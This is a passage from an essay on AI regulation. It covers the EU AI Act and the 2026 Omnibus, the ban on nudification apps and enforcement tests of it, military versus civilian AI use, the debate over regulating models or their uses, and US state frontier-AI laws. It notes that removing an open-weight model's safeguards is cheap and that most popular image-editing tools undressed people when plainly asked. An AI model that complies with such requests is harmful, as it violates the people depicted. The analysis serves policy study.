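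A company can also change the model itself. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies a model may take on a developer's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in this example, a third is 10²⁵ operations. Stripping an open-weight model's safeguards takes far less compute. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $3,000 buys about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/8,000 of that threshold. The guideline is sensible for companies that rebuild a model, but it will miss the cheap changes that matter most for misuse.

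### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts by 12 months, to August 2028, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

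The Act's duties on model developers went ahead. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, when chatbots also had to start telling users that they aren't human. Most of the rules on high-risk uses have yet to take effect, even though the Act began as a law about uses.

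The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the bodies to apply them. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, so the timetable doesn't reliably show which approach is easier. Still, rules on uses need standards for many kinds of product and inspectors in 27 countries, while one office in Brussels can supervise the few companies that train the largest models. During the delay, data protection and discrimination law still apply to a supermarket that lets a chatbot choose its staff.

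### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned selling, supplying or using in the EU any AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Action became urgent after the chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing feature on the social network X in late December 2025 and users made huge numbers of sexual images of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

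This should be an easy case for a rule on use, because the harm is specific, a legislator can define it, and hardly anyone has an honest reason to cause it. But the technology is general, so a model that can change the colour of someone's shirt in an image can often remove it too.

The ban therefore prohibits systems intended for making such images, but it covers a general image editor only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The Omnibus suggests precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. So the ban is a pure use rule for dedicated apps, but for general-purpose systems it fails condition (b), that the rules take effect without a redesign. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden images, and other uses of the same software remain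 legal.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites could still be opened in Germany and Italy on the ban's first morning. The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated photo to avoid using one of a real person. None of the ten sites rejected the photo because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. The sites relied mostly on a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. Strictly speaking, undressing someone who doesn't exist isn't an offence, but a tick box doesn't check whether the person in the photo is real.

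The tenth site was subject to Estonian law and seemed to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That fits the view that the ban works best on businesses legally based in the EU, but one site on one day is weak evidence.

The first day is too early to judge the ban as a whole. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide in October 2026, which gives researchers a baseline. Visits were probably rising before the ban. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, though the two lists of sites may differ.

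### Who the ban can reach

Authorities can most easily reach the large companies that the sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and Indicator had found more than 25,000 adverts for such tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies are a partial chokepoint. A site that disappears from search results and can't take card payments will lose most of its casual users, even if authorities can't reach its owner.

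In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want to extend legal duties to payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register domain names. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. That figure includes traces such as old search results and pages advertising deepfake tools. They found fake sexual images still online for eight members, all women. They say most of the harm is on small sites, which are often offshore.

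Operators abroad are harder to punish. The Act applies to anyone who supplies AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows. But an operator with no staff or money in Europe can ignore a fine. Some European governments also weren't ready to enforce the ban. Austria still hadn't named an authority to do so on the day the ban began, according to Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party. Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Scotland's experience supports her comparison, since lowering the drink-driving limit there without extra policing achieved little.

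The sites use models that anyone can copy. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, the open-weight family that Airbnb also uses. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* describes tests by the non-profit AI Forensics on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools there undressed a woman when asked in plain words. AI Forensics also set up a fake editing tool that only recorded requests, and it received more than a thousand in a week. Nearly three-quarters were sexual, and 83 per cent of those asked it to undress the person in a photo.

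Hugging Face's rules forbid such images, but only 3 per cent of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation. Defenders of open-source software reply that a library of models isn't a nudification service, and that the same reasoning would make any cloud company responsible for its customers. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports a similar warning from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that only the largest companies could afford to publish an open model if developers were liable for every misuse of it. The new rules partly reflect this concern by making anyone who removes a model's safeguards responsible for the altered system.

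The Act's duties on users exempt purely personal activity, as Conventus Law discusses, so they don't apply to someone who downloads a model and makes the images at home. Other laws may apply, especially if the pictures show children, and a 2024 directive requires EU countries to make publishing fake sexual images of people a crime by June 2027. But police are unlikely to learn about the images until someone shares them, so rules against making them at home are hard to enforce, as drunk-driving rules were before number plates and breath tests.

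### Where civilian and military uses separate

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Rules on those uses would probably have to come from agreements between states, which brings back Vaynman and Volpe's problem of telling forbidden uses from permitted ones. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, argues that the answer depends on the stage of a model's life:

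| Stage | How easily an observer can tell military use from civilian |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very hard, since the same methods serve both |
| Data | Hard, though specialised data from late in training reveals more |
| Compute | Hard to moderately easy, since large data centres are visible but chips have many uses |
| Trained model | Harder as the model becomes more general |
| Software built on the model | Moderately easy |
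| Military hardware | Easy |

The same model, with the same weights, can help a company plan deliveries or an army supply its troops. The purpose of a missile launcher is much easier to identify. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin was open to the deployment of a version in the Black Sea because it could stop missiles from Iran but would have done little against Russian ones. Russia could infer the system's purpose from the hardware's limited capabilities.

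Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons to limits on models. His precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and watch crews destroy them without having to judge what anyone intended.

Hickey based the ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and armed forces have adopted general-purpose models much faster than he expected. In 2024 he described military use as very limited. By early 2026 the Pentagon's targeting platform ran Claude, which a rival could not have discovered by counting American missiles. Limits on hardware could still restrain autonomous drones, but they would do little to restrain AI's use in cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or the choice of targets.

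The nudification ban follows the same pattern in civilian life. Anyone can recognise an app that offers to undress people in photos, but an inspector who had just the underlying model's weights would learn only that the model edits pictures well. By the time a use becomes visible, the model may be on thousands of computers.

### The case for regulating uses instead of models

Many computer scientists think the law should still regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024 that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. To judge whether the blender is safe, an inspector has to examine the blender, not just its motor. On this view, a law that holds developers responsible for everything their models might do is like one that holds motor makers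 responsible for bombs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, give the most developed version in *AI as Normal Technology*. They start by noting that a model usually lacks the context of a request. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a shop writing to customers or a fraudster writing to victims, and a model that refuses both is useless to the shop. The defences that work against fraudulent email, such as spam filters and browser warnings about suspicious sites, are outside the model and work whoever wrote the message.

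More broadly, they argue for *resilience*, a society's ability to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly, and this would leave time to strengthen defences. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They expect such restrictions to fail as models become cheaper to build. The restrictions would also make everyone depend on those companies, so one theft or mistake could affect the whole world. They would rather spend money on securing software, reporting incidents and protecting institutions such as a free press.

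Rules on uses also spare people who do nothing wrong. A hospital and a blackmailer may run the same image model, but a law against blackmail does not burden the hospital.

### Harms that are too severe or too well hidden

Most rules on use rely on punishment after the event. Suppose someone gains *G* from breaking a rule, has a probability *p* of being caught and would then pay a fine *F*. The fine should deter them if

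*p* × *F* > *G*

If a nudification site earns €1 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance of being fined, the fine must be more than €20 million for the expected loss to exceed the earnings. The AI Act's maximum of €35 million is high enough, but an owner with €2 million can't pay more than that, which reduces the expected loss to only €100,000. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works poorly when the people who cause harm can't pay for it or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that rules imposed in advance then become more attractive.

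A person who wants to start a pandemic is an extreme case of both problems. No fine could match the harm, prison may not deter someone who expects to die, and punishment wouldn't bring back the victims. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, therefore want rules that apply to the most capable models before release. They add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that models spread quickly once released.

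Hidden misuse may do limited harm each time but continue for years. A rejected job applicant can't sue over an employer's use of a chatbot if she doesn't know about it. A citizen whose government uses AI to read her messages is in an even worse position, because the same government is responsible for enforcing the law.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first objection by arguing that restricting models is a poor defence against terrorists too. An attacker needs only one model without safeguards, from anywhere in the world, while defences outside the model protect against every attacker. To make a virus, an attacker still has to obtain DNA, equipment and practical skill. Screening DNA orders would stop some attackers whether they got their instructions from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

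This is a good reply for biology, but it gives up part of the original position. DNA screening controls a scarce input before anyone has committed a crime. So for the worst biological harm, the case for leaving models alone depends on a chokepoint elsewhere, which has gaps of its own. Cyberattacks have no equivalent chokepoint, and resilience against them means finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. AI helps with that, but a hospital with old software and no security staff may not install the fix for months.

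The argument also depends on society having time to prepare. An open-weight model took five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Both sides can cite this, because it suggests that restrictions on models don't last long and that society has much less than decades to prepare. Neither restrictions on models nor defences outside them are likely to be enough alone.

Neither side has a good way to deal with hidden misuse by governments. Testing a model before release won't show which ministry will buy it, and resilience against a government depends more on courts, journalists and elections than on anything specific to AI.

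### American state laws on developers

California has been on both sides of this argument. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, complaining that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which also applies to developers. New York and Illinois have followed:

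| State | Takes effect | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

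The New York law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first any state has required of such companies.

Unlike the European draft, none of these three laws sorts AI systems by purpose. California's law covers catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model's help with a biological weapon kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It places no duties on people who use AI to commit fraud or on employers who use it carelessly. Because of the revenue limit, a smaller company could also publish the weights of a very capable model with far fewer duties than Anthropic or OpenAI would have.

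The laws do little to separate safety from use. Each developer writes its own framework, so its staff still decide which misuse to guard against and how. This falls short of condition (a), that someone else sets the rules. An auditor in Illinois will be able to check whether a company keeps its promises, but the company chooses most of them.

Illinois also regulates the use of AI in hiring directly. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants and required them to tell applicants when AI plays a part in hiring. The same rule applies whether the employer uses an expensive hiring product or a free chatbot, and no developer has to retrain a model to comply. The notice is meant to solve the problem of the supermarket manager, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know was used. But it depends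 on employers sending it, and New York City's experience suggests that many won't.
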